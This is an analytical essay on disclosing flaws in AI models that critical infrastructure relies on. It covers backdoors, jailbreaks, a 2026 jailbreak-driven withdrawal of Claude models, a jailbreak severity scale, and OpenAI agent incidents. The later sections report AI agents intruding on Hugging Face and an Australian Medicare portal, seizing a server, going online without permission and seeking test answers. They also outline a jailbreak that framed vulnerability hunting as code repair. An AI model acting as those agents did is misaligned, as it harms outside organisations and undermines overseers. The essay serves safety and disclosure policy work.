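# Disclosing a serious flaw in an AI system that critical infrastructure depends on

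## The problem and its terms

Hospitals, banks and power companies now do part of their work with AI models that other organisations train and own. If one of these models turns out to be unsafe, whoever notices first has to decide whom to tell and when, and somebody has to decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime. People who find security holes in ordinary software have faced such decisions for decades. Structural engineers, bank regulators, airlines and makers of heart devices have faced them in other forms.

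Suppose an engineer works for a company whose language model drafts discharge summaries at two thousand hospitals. During a test, she finds that when a patient's record contains a certain meaningless string of characters, the summary leaves out the patient's drug allergies. This happens in 46 of 50 trials with the string and in none of 500 without it, so chance is not a plausible explanation. It looks like a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and can trigger with a particular input. But she does not know who would have planted it, whether the string is the whole trigger or only part of it, or whether other strings cause worse errors. Perhaps nobody planted it, and the model learned the association by accident from its training data. She knows of no patient who has been harmed.

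If she waits for better evidence, patients stay exposed to the flaw. A public warning today could show an attacker what to type to exploit it. Withdrawing the model would force two thousand hospitals to write their summaries some other way starting tonight, and those methods would produce mistakes too.

The engineer has found a *flaw*, a condition or behaviour of an AI system that lets it break a safety or security requirement, whether or not harm has yet occurred. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report such problems, uses the word in much the same broad sense and keeps "incident" for a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. The engineer is the *discoverer*, meaning whoever first learns of the flaw. Her company is the *developer*, the organisation that trains the model and can change or withdraw it. The hospitals are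 *operators*, organisations that use the model in running critical infrastructure. *Critical infrastructure* means services whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as power, water, hospitals, payments and transport.

### Disclosure, quiet repair and withdrawal

The company can choose whom to tell about the flaw and how much to reveal. It could tell the hospitals' IT staff, a regulator, the firms that build the model into patient-record software, or everyone. It could announce only that there is a problem with allergies, or publish the string itself. The standard compromise in software security is *coordinated disclosure*, in which those who can repair a flaw hear of it first and the public hears later, usually by an agreed date. The period in between, when those who know about the flaw agree to keep it secret, is called an *embargo*. AI had no such established procedure when Cattell,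 Ghosh and Kaffee wrote *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024).

An embargo is more likely to leak with every party that joins it. If each party has a one in a thousand chance of leaking, independently of the others, twenty software vendors keep the secret with probability 0.999^20, about 98%. Two thousand hospitals keep it with probability 0.999^2000, about 14%. The one in a thousand is a guess and real leaks are not independent, but the risk very likely still grows with the number of parties. Telling operators but not the public is therefore a real option only when there are few operators, since a flaw disclosed to many of them will probably become public eventually.

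*Quiet repair* means fixing a flaw without telling the public, and sometimes without telling the operators. Attackers learn nothing from it, at least at first. But a repair only changes what the model does next. If someone has already used the trigger, summaries with missing allergies remain in patients' files, and a hospital that hasn't been told about the flaw has no reason to look for them.

*Withdrawal* means taking a model out of use, for everyone or for some uses or users. A *rollback*, which replaces the flawed version with an earlier one, is a milder step, but it only helps if the earlier version doesn't have the flaw. How disruptive withdrawal is depends mostly on the *fallback*, which can be another model, an older system or trained staff able to do the work. A hospital whose doctors wrote their own summaries until last year has a fallback, but it may have lost it if it has since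 cut the hours for that work.

A developer can decide how much to disclose about a flaw separately from how far to withdraw the model. The engineer's company could tell the hospitals but not the public while it works on a repair. It could switch the model off for discharge summaries and prescribing, where a missing allergy can kill, and leave it running for billing codes. Or it could roll every hospital back and describe the change as maintenance. Some combinations do not work, though. A total withdrawal discloses something even if the company stays silent, because people will ask why a model vanished from two thousand hospitals overnight. The hospitals' guesses may then start a *run*, in which each party rushes to leave partly because it expects the others to. A hospital that thinks the rest are about to move to a rival model with limited capacity has a reason to move first, whatever it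 believes about the flaw.

### Four kinds of flaw

How dangerous it is to publish depends on what a stranger could do with the news.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Publishing one lets strangers use it directly, because the method is usually just text that anyone who can type to the model can copy. The same jailbreak may work on several models. Longpre and colleagues describe "universal" flaws that can affect many general-purpose systems. They also note that people already post many jailbreaks on social media, so keeping one secret sometimes does little good. In a hospital, the risk depends on whose text reaches the prompt. A chatbot for patients takes text from anybody, while a tool that drafts handover notes for nurses takes it mainly from staff and the patient's record.

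The dangerous information about a backdoor is its trigger. Whoever planted the backdoor can use it from the first day, but a stranger who hears only that it exists must first find the trigger. A notice that omits the trigger therefore reveals much less than a jailbreak write-up does. Even so, skilled people can learn from it where to look, and the planter has a reason to use the backdoor before it is removed. Once the trigger is public, anyone who can get text in front of the model can set off the backdoor. If the model writes discharge summaries, a referral letter containing the trigger would be enough. But hospitals also need the trigger so they can screen incoming records and search old ones.

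A *misaligned model* pursues aims or follows habits that its developer did not intend and no outsider induced. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, sort the warning signs into seven groups. One is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues an aim that worked well in training but causes harm in unfamiliar situations. By February 2026 they had recorded evidence for all seven, from experiments and from models in ordinary use. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) has since cited further incidents to illustrate how hard AI agents are to align and control.

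A misaligned model can cause harm without an attacker, so keeping the flaw secret protects nobody from the model itself. The case for telling operators early is therefore stronger here than for a jailbreak. I think publication still carries risks, because someone who knows which circumstances trigger the behaviour may be able to create them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list, among documented behaviours, models that act differently when they detect an evaluation, so a detailed public account of how testers caught one model could also spoil the test if it ended up in the next model's training data.

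Theft and tampering concern a model's *weights*, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. A thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can search privately for jailbreaks that also work on the version in the hospitals. News of the theft doesn't give other people anything they can use unless the thief posts the files. Withdrawing the model does not disable the stolen copy. In tampering, an intruder changes the weights of the model that operators are running. The intruder may plant a backdoor this way, and then the danger again lies in the trigger. The obvious remedy is to roll back to an earlier copy, provided the developer can tell which copy is clean.

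Someone who discovers a flaw may not know what caused it. The engineer's evidence is consistent with a backdoor planted during training, later tampering by an intruder, or an innocent accident. An attacker could use the string equally well in all three cases. Experiments are needed to determine whether testing can reliably find such flaws and whether further training can remove them.

### Who finds the flaw, and what they can do about it

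Only the developer can repair a model for everyone. If it runs the model on computers it controls, it can also withdraw the model for everyone within hours. If it has released the weights for anyone to download, it can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. The developer's employees do not hold these powers personally. An engineer who finds a flaw can report it to her managers, and if they do not act on the report, she can go outside the company at some risk to herself.

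An operator can disconnect its own copy or connection, confine the model to harmless tasks, and put staff back on the work, but it cannot change the model. It also sees only its own results, so a hospital that gets a few odd summaries cannot know that forty others are getting them too.

An outside researcher can only report the flaw, and even that takes effort because, as Longpre and colleagues found, organisations that receive reports do not pass them on by default. Government bodies vary most. Some have the legal power to order a company to act, while others can only advise, and an intelligence agency that finds a jailbreak may prefer to keep it secret.

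Often a company between the developer and the operators buys access to a model and builds it into a product such as patient-record software. This company can switch off the feature that uses the model, or swap in another model, without the developer's help. It may also be the only party that knows which operators have the feature.

### How far infrastructure depends on AI models

The fullest figures come from American hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. They estimate that 81% of hospitals used AI and 77% used generative AI, the kind that writes text. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) put generative AI use at 31.5% of hospitals in 2024 and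 expected it to reach only about half by the end of 2025. The most common use in 2025 was turning recordings of consultations into clinical notes, which 73% of hospitals did. About 70% used AI to predict how inpatients would fare, 41% to recommend treatments, and 34% to write discharge summaries, as in the engineer's case.

A hospital counts as a user in these surveys if it runs even one AI tool, so the percentages measure how widely AI is used better than how much hospitals depend on it. A Deloitte survey cited by HIT Consultant (2026) found less extensive use, with about 30% of health systems running generative AI at scale in selected areas and 2% across the whole organisation.

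The supply of hospital record software is concentrated. Just over half of the hospitals that Richwine and colleagues studied used one vendor, Epic, and Epic's customers were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted either predictive or generative AI. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their record vendor. Outside suppliers matter more for generative tools. Among hospitals that adopted these, 85% got them from third parties and 61% from their record vendor, with many using both. The survey data record who built each tool but not which model it runs on, so ten products from ten companies could all use the same model. Richwine and colleagues suspect that even the tools hospitals call their own are mostly adaptations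 of commercial ones.

Chang and colleagues report that in 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79% had checked or monitored models after installation. These figures don't reassure me much about backdoors, because a model with a backdoor performs normally until the trigger arrives and would pass an ordinary accuracy test.

British finance offers the best evidence on the difference between advice and control. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results of a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about *agents*, AI systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of the firms and carried out actions within predefined rules at 46%. Only 2% had agents that could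 start and finish actions with little human involvement, but that figure alone overstates the sector's caution, given the 46% whose agents act within rules. No more than 9% expected to use agents for the most sensitive jobs, such as executing trades or starting payments, even within a year.

Whether a model advises or acts affects every choice a discoverer makes. When it advises, a person can catch a bad output before it does damage, and withdrawing the model slows the operator's work and lowers its quality somewhat. When it acts, damage can happen before anyone notices, and withdrawing it removes a working part of the service. Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though. If a fluent summary leaves out a patient's allergies, for example, the doctor reading it sees nothing on the page to make her suspicious.

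The same survey shows that banks and insurers rely on third parties, which supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported relationships. That figure concerns computing more than models. For models, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the top three providers' share at 44%. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 凤凰网财经. Fallbacks may also be getting weaker, since participants quoted in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) thought that switching providers could become harder as firms build models into their core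 processes.

Power companies seem to use AI mainly for forecasting and maintenance. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use it to forecast demand and 53% use it to monitor equipment and predict maintenance. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, an analyst's note on grid operations, describes real-time autonomous control as still limited. However, 27% of energy and utility companies told S&P Global that agentic AI was "fully integrated" across the organisation. Both findings can be true if most of the agents are used in offices rather than control rooms, but I have not seen that shown. AI may also be moving into control rooms, as the US Department of Energy is paying for AI tools to support grid operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

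In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such a utility could receive a full disclosure of a backdoor and still be unable to find out whether anyone had used it.

All of this evidence has weaknesses. The data on firms and hospitals is self-reported, the British sample is small, and much of the material on power comes from consultancies and the trade press. None of the figures cover water companies, so they don't show how far water supply depends on AI. The evidence is weakest on which operators run which model, and for what, which is what someone who discovers a flaw would want to know first. A developer that sells through cloud platforms and software vendors may not know this either.

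## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every user. Both were three days old. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. When the US government heard about it, it barred foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic saw no way to comply except by cutting off everyone. Within three weeks the case had gone through private disclosure, total withdrawal, repair and a staged return. Most of the public evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome, so the source of each claim matters.

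### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

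Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that same week, found a way past its safeguards and promptly notified Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that it remains unclear why Amazon ran the tests and when it first contacted Anthropic. Anthropic had at most three days to respond before the government stepped in, and possibly much less.

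So far this was the usual first step of coordinated disclosure. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was handling the government's response to Mythos because AI-driven attacks could endanger the financial system. Jassy reached Bessent that day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. Nolan heard this from two people familiar with Amazon, which has an obvious interest in not appearing to have prompted the government to act against a company it part-owns.

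On Friday officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. When the deadline passed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

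Two weeks of talks and testing followed. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

### Why an order about foreigners removed the models for everyone

American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The order applied to every foreign national inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own noncitizen employees (Fortune, 2026).

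To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship. It had no reliable way to check that in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Billing addresses wouldn't have helped much, since many foreigners live in the United States. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

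A developer can withdraw a model from some users only if it can tell its users apart. The same problem would arise if a regulator ordered a developer to cut off hospitals but not offices, and the developer sold through resellers that don't report what their customers do. Kahn points out that the order also kept noncitizen employees from working on the models, and some of them may have been people Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

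### The dispute over severity

The fullest description of the jailbreak comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems. It complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. The concern is that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same approach on somebody else's code.

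The government never published its full reasoning. CNAS quotes officials as saying that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the reasoning was that if researchers in America could get past the safeguards, so could foreign adversaries. This argument is stronger than many of its critics allowed, because Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for the public, and it relied on Fable 5's safeguards to withhold them. Within three days, a simple change of approach had got past those safeguards. Officials could not know that afternoon how much else the same approach would unlock. CNAS also reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had built a jailbreak for single exchanges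 with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

Anthropic said on 12 June that the vulnerabilities in the jailbreak demonstration were minor and previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. By 30 June it had reported that three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic listed, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code. Anthropic had a large financial stake in this finding because it had recently filed to list its shares. But Amazon and the government both had the original report, and anyone with access to the other models could have checked the comparison.

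The comparison shows that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's test were easy to find, but not that the jailbreak would have failed on hard ones. Testing that would mean giving Fable 5 code in which Mythos 5 had found a vulnerability that weaker models missed, and seeing whether Fable 5 found it when asked in the same indirect way. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test. Anthropic's case about what Amazon demonstrated is strong, but the government had reasonable grounds to want more testing, which nobody could have done in 90 minutes.

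Some of the disagreement may come from two ways of describing the same output. Moussouris wrote about scripts that confirm a patch works, and Anthropic wrote about code that demonstrates an exploit. Testing a patch often means trying to exploit the flaw it is meant to fix, so these may be the same thing. Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities it wants Fable 5 to block, so by Anthropic's own rules the safeguards had probably let through something they should have stopped, although something of little value to an attacker.

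Moussouris thought the behaviour was not a bypass, and that removing it would make the model worse at defence. She co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She came to the case through Anthropic, and had earlier spent years renegotiating export controls on hacking software because they obstructed defenders. She appears to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

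Many others supported her without having read it. SC Media reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and about 100 a day later, by Kahn's count. The signatories, who included people from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos, wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", and that losing them hurt defenders more than attackers.

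These two claims are hard to reconcile, because defenders lose little from the withdrawal of Fable 5 if other models are nearly as good, and attackers also gain from having it if it is much better. Both claims can be true only if Fable 5's advantage lies in work other than the kind Amazon demonstrated, or if defenders make more use of it than attackers do. Either condition is plausible, but the letter is better evidence of what security professionals want from these models than of how serious this jailbreak was.

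The harshness of the response is also a poor guide to how serious the flaw was, because the government and Anthropic were already at odds. Nolan traces some of the ill feeling to a dispute over a Pentagon contract. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials accused Anthropic of disregarding a 2 June executive order on AI security. An unnamed source told Axios that the choice of Moussouris as reviewer had made things worse, because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat". Another, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that an "attitude fix" might settle the dispute. CyberScoop notes that an OpenAI product with similar abilities to find and patch vulnerabilities faced no restriction. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks export limits on AI models may sometimes be justified, asked whether security concerns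 were really the reason for this one.

Statements from anonymous officials are weak evidence of motive. How the finding was passed on is better documented, and it matters to anyone deciding whom to tell about a flaw. Amazon's technical finding reached the Treasury through a phone call between a chief executive and a cabinet member. Anthropic says the government then gave it only verbal evidence. The danger of the jailbreak depended on which vulnerabilities the model had found and which other models could find them, and such details are easily lost in a phone call.

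### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new *classifier* instead of trying to remove the ability from the model. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the output in the remaining cases is too vague to help an attacker.

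The figure covers one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on it. Even for that technique, a patient attacker could get past a filter that misses 1% of attempts. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic also monitors use and can shut down a persistent attacker. This is why Anthropic relies on several layers of defence instead of one very good filter.

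According to Anthropic's post, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The post does not say that CAISI verified the 99% figure, although *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says that CAISI did so independently.

The new classifier hinders legitimate work. Anthropic concedes that it wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but has published no figure. Because attacks are rare, even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and that a classifier catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless requests. It then flags about 100 harmless requests for every attack. These rates are invented, but a filter on a popular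 coding tool will always face a similar imbalance.

Even before the repair, Fable 5 blocked many requests that were probably harmless, because Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to leave what it calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic regarded the Amazon jailbreak as an intrusion into that margin, and the repair that closed the gap also blocks more requests from honest users. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have to use the weaker model when Fable 5 blocks their requests.

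Anthropic might have been able to avoid the full withdrawal by sending all requests involving code to Opus 4.8 while it trained the classifier, since Fable 5 could already hand requests to that older model. That would have removed much of what people used Fable 5 for, but left it available for everything else. None of the published accounts shows whether either side considered this, or whether the government would have accepted it.

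### A scale for jailbreaks

When the order arrived, developers and officials had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

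The scale adds up scores on four measures. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. Breadth is how many different targets and tasks it works on, and a method that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. In the published examples at each end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and help with a standard database attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

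A reasonable scoring of the Amazon jailbreak from the public accounts looks like this:

| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero on the evidence so far | Weaker models matched every result in the report |
| Breadth | Low, but above zero | It worked on several vulnerabilities, all within one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Middling | The request was simple, but the researchers then needed several steps by hand |
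| Discoverability | High, then the maximum | It was easy to stumble on, and the press had described it by 15 June |

Under the draft rules, a finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that led to the worldwide withdrawal of both models therefore gets the lowest possible rating. If harder tests had shown even a slight capability gain, the other three scores would have counted and the jailbreak would have rated at least CJS-1. Evaluators can also raise a calculated level, but not lower it, and one of the listed reasons for raising it is that no repair is available soon. Moussouris's claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, which was an argument for leaving Fable 5 alone, would therefore count towards a higher rating on this scale.

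Measuring gain against existing tools makes sense if the aim is to estimate how much an attacker benefits. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell just before then would have given attackers something valuable, but finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner detects it. For the same reason, a demonstration on known vulnerabilities tends to score zero even if the jailbreak could do much more, so the rating depends heavily on what the testers tried.

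The CNAS paper proposes four measures, three of which resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is new and measures whether a jailbreak works in one exchange, in a long conversation or throughout an extended task that the model carries out by itself. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants and test them on models from across the industry. That would have filled the gap in Anthropic's evidence, and developers would no longer be the only ones assessing flaws in their own models.

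Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, first complain that researchers often have no official way to report a jailbreak and that most existing programmes impose sweeping secrecy agreements. They too object to self-grading. Developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack, so they have a reason to understate what outsiders find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the new scale and want other developers to adopt it. They also praise a reporting channel that Anthropic opened for Fable 5 after the order. Anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. The channel pays nothing and covers only hacking. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons still forbids participants to publish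 without its consent, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure more than to the size of the risk.

The scale's biggest omission for critical infrastructure is where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can act on live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The scale also measures only how much a jailbreak helps with hacking. A jailbreak that made a hospital's model leave drug allergies out of discharge summaries could be rated CJS-0 because it would give an attacker no new hacking ability, even though it would put patients at risk.

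### What defenders and allies lost

The order was in force for 18 days. Security teams were without Fable 5 for slightly longer, and the first American organisations to regain Mythos 5 had been without it for two weeks. Moussouris argued that attackers meanwhile carried on with GPT-5.5 and models from outside the United States. Her account and the press reports of the open letter contain no figures for vulnerabilities that went unfound or attacks that succeeded because of the withdrawal. The harm to defenders is therefore plausible but unmeasured, as is any benefit from keeping the models away from attackers.

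Foreign users lost more than Americans did. When Mythos 5 first came back, only American organisations could use it, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners. *Cybersecurity Experts Revolt Against AI Ban That ‘Helps Attackers More Than Defenders’*, an article on the minor technology site Gadget Review, says that 150 organisations in 15 countries had been using Mythos, a figure that does not appear in Anthropic's posts. As worded, the order also shut out the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

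Many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, an essay written within days of the order. They must have started with an earlier version, since Mythos 5 was so new, and they may have kept it, because Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. They were alarmed that an American decision could cut them off so suddenly. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate and former interior minister, wrote that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week before the order, according to the essay, the Trump administration had insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American national security staff depend on. The order made Anthropic do much the same thing to American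 allies.

A power company or hospital outside the United States could lose its model with less than a day's notice, on the orders of a government it has no say in, because of a flaw that doesn't affect it. A second model from another American developer would be a poor fallback if the next order covered both.

This withdrawal was nonetheless about as easy as a total withdrawal can be. Nobody can grow very dependent on a model in three days, and every older Claude model stayed available. An operator that had switched to Fable 5 on the Tuesday could switch back on the Friday, and its staff would still remember how to work the old way. If Anthropic had withdrawn a model that hospitals had used for two years, some of them would have had no earlier arrangement to return to.

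The flaw was also relatively easy to handle. It could do harm only if somebody exploited it, and the published accounts describe no real attack that used it. Anthropic could easily measure the repair by repeating the known technique and counting how often the classifier stopped it. With a misaligned model, there may be no known request to repeat, and a classifier trained to spot suspicious requests could miss harm that no user had asked for.

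## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026: who was told, and when

Outsiders found the jailbreak in Fable 5 and reported it to the developer. In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, the company's own AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during training and testing, and the company itself held the records that showed they had done it. A victim might discover an intrusion on its own, but it would struggle to identify whose agents were responsible until OpenAI disclosed the incident. How long victims waited depended on how quickly OpenAI noticed each incident and then told anyone.

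### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into its systems and copied credentials, private code and some private data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do, and the agents went looking for the answers to the test. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, an internal research model never meant for release was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, took part with fewer safeguards than the customer version.

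Hugging Face caught the intrusion without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and said the company had contacted law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating after an alert about odd activity inside its own network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, compared findings with Hugging Face, and realised that both companies were investigating the same intruder. OpenAI began containment that day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

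*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) gives a similar account, citing people familiar with the investigation. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted Hugging Face. According to Reuters, OpenAI did not notice the troubling behaviour until a week or more after it began. OpenAI's own dates put the alert eight days after the break-in started.

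The gap is much longer if counted from the first warning. In late May an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using an internal software server as a message board and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the same hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the server. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

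OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. During the six weeks or so between the first sighting and the break-in, different people at OpenAI had different pieces of the evidence. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI did report one flaw promptly during those weeks. On 6 July, the day after finding that agents had taken over the server, it told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the vulnerability the agents had used. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers such reports and lists the conditions under which OpenAI may publish a flaw in somebody else's software, such as the vendor's permission or credible evidence of active exploitation. OpenAI later admitted that it had no clear standard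 for reporting misbehaviour by its own models.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under a new rule, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

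### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says the agent reached no patient records. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the exposed material as aggregate data and file names.

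*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) arranges into a timeline almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email was sent.

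News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the incident, at least 29 more passed before it wrote to the agency, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government. The first two figures are an upper and a lower limit because OpenAI may have found the breach some days before 12 August.

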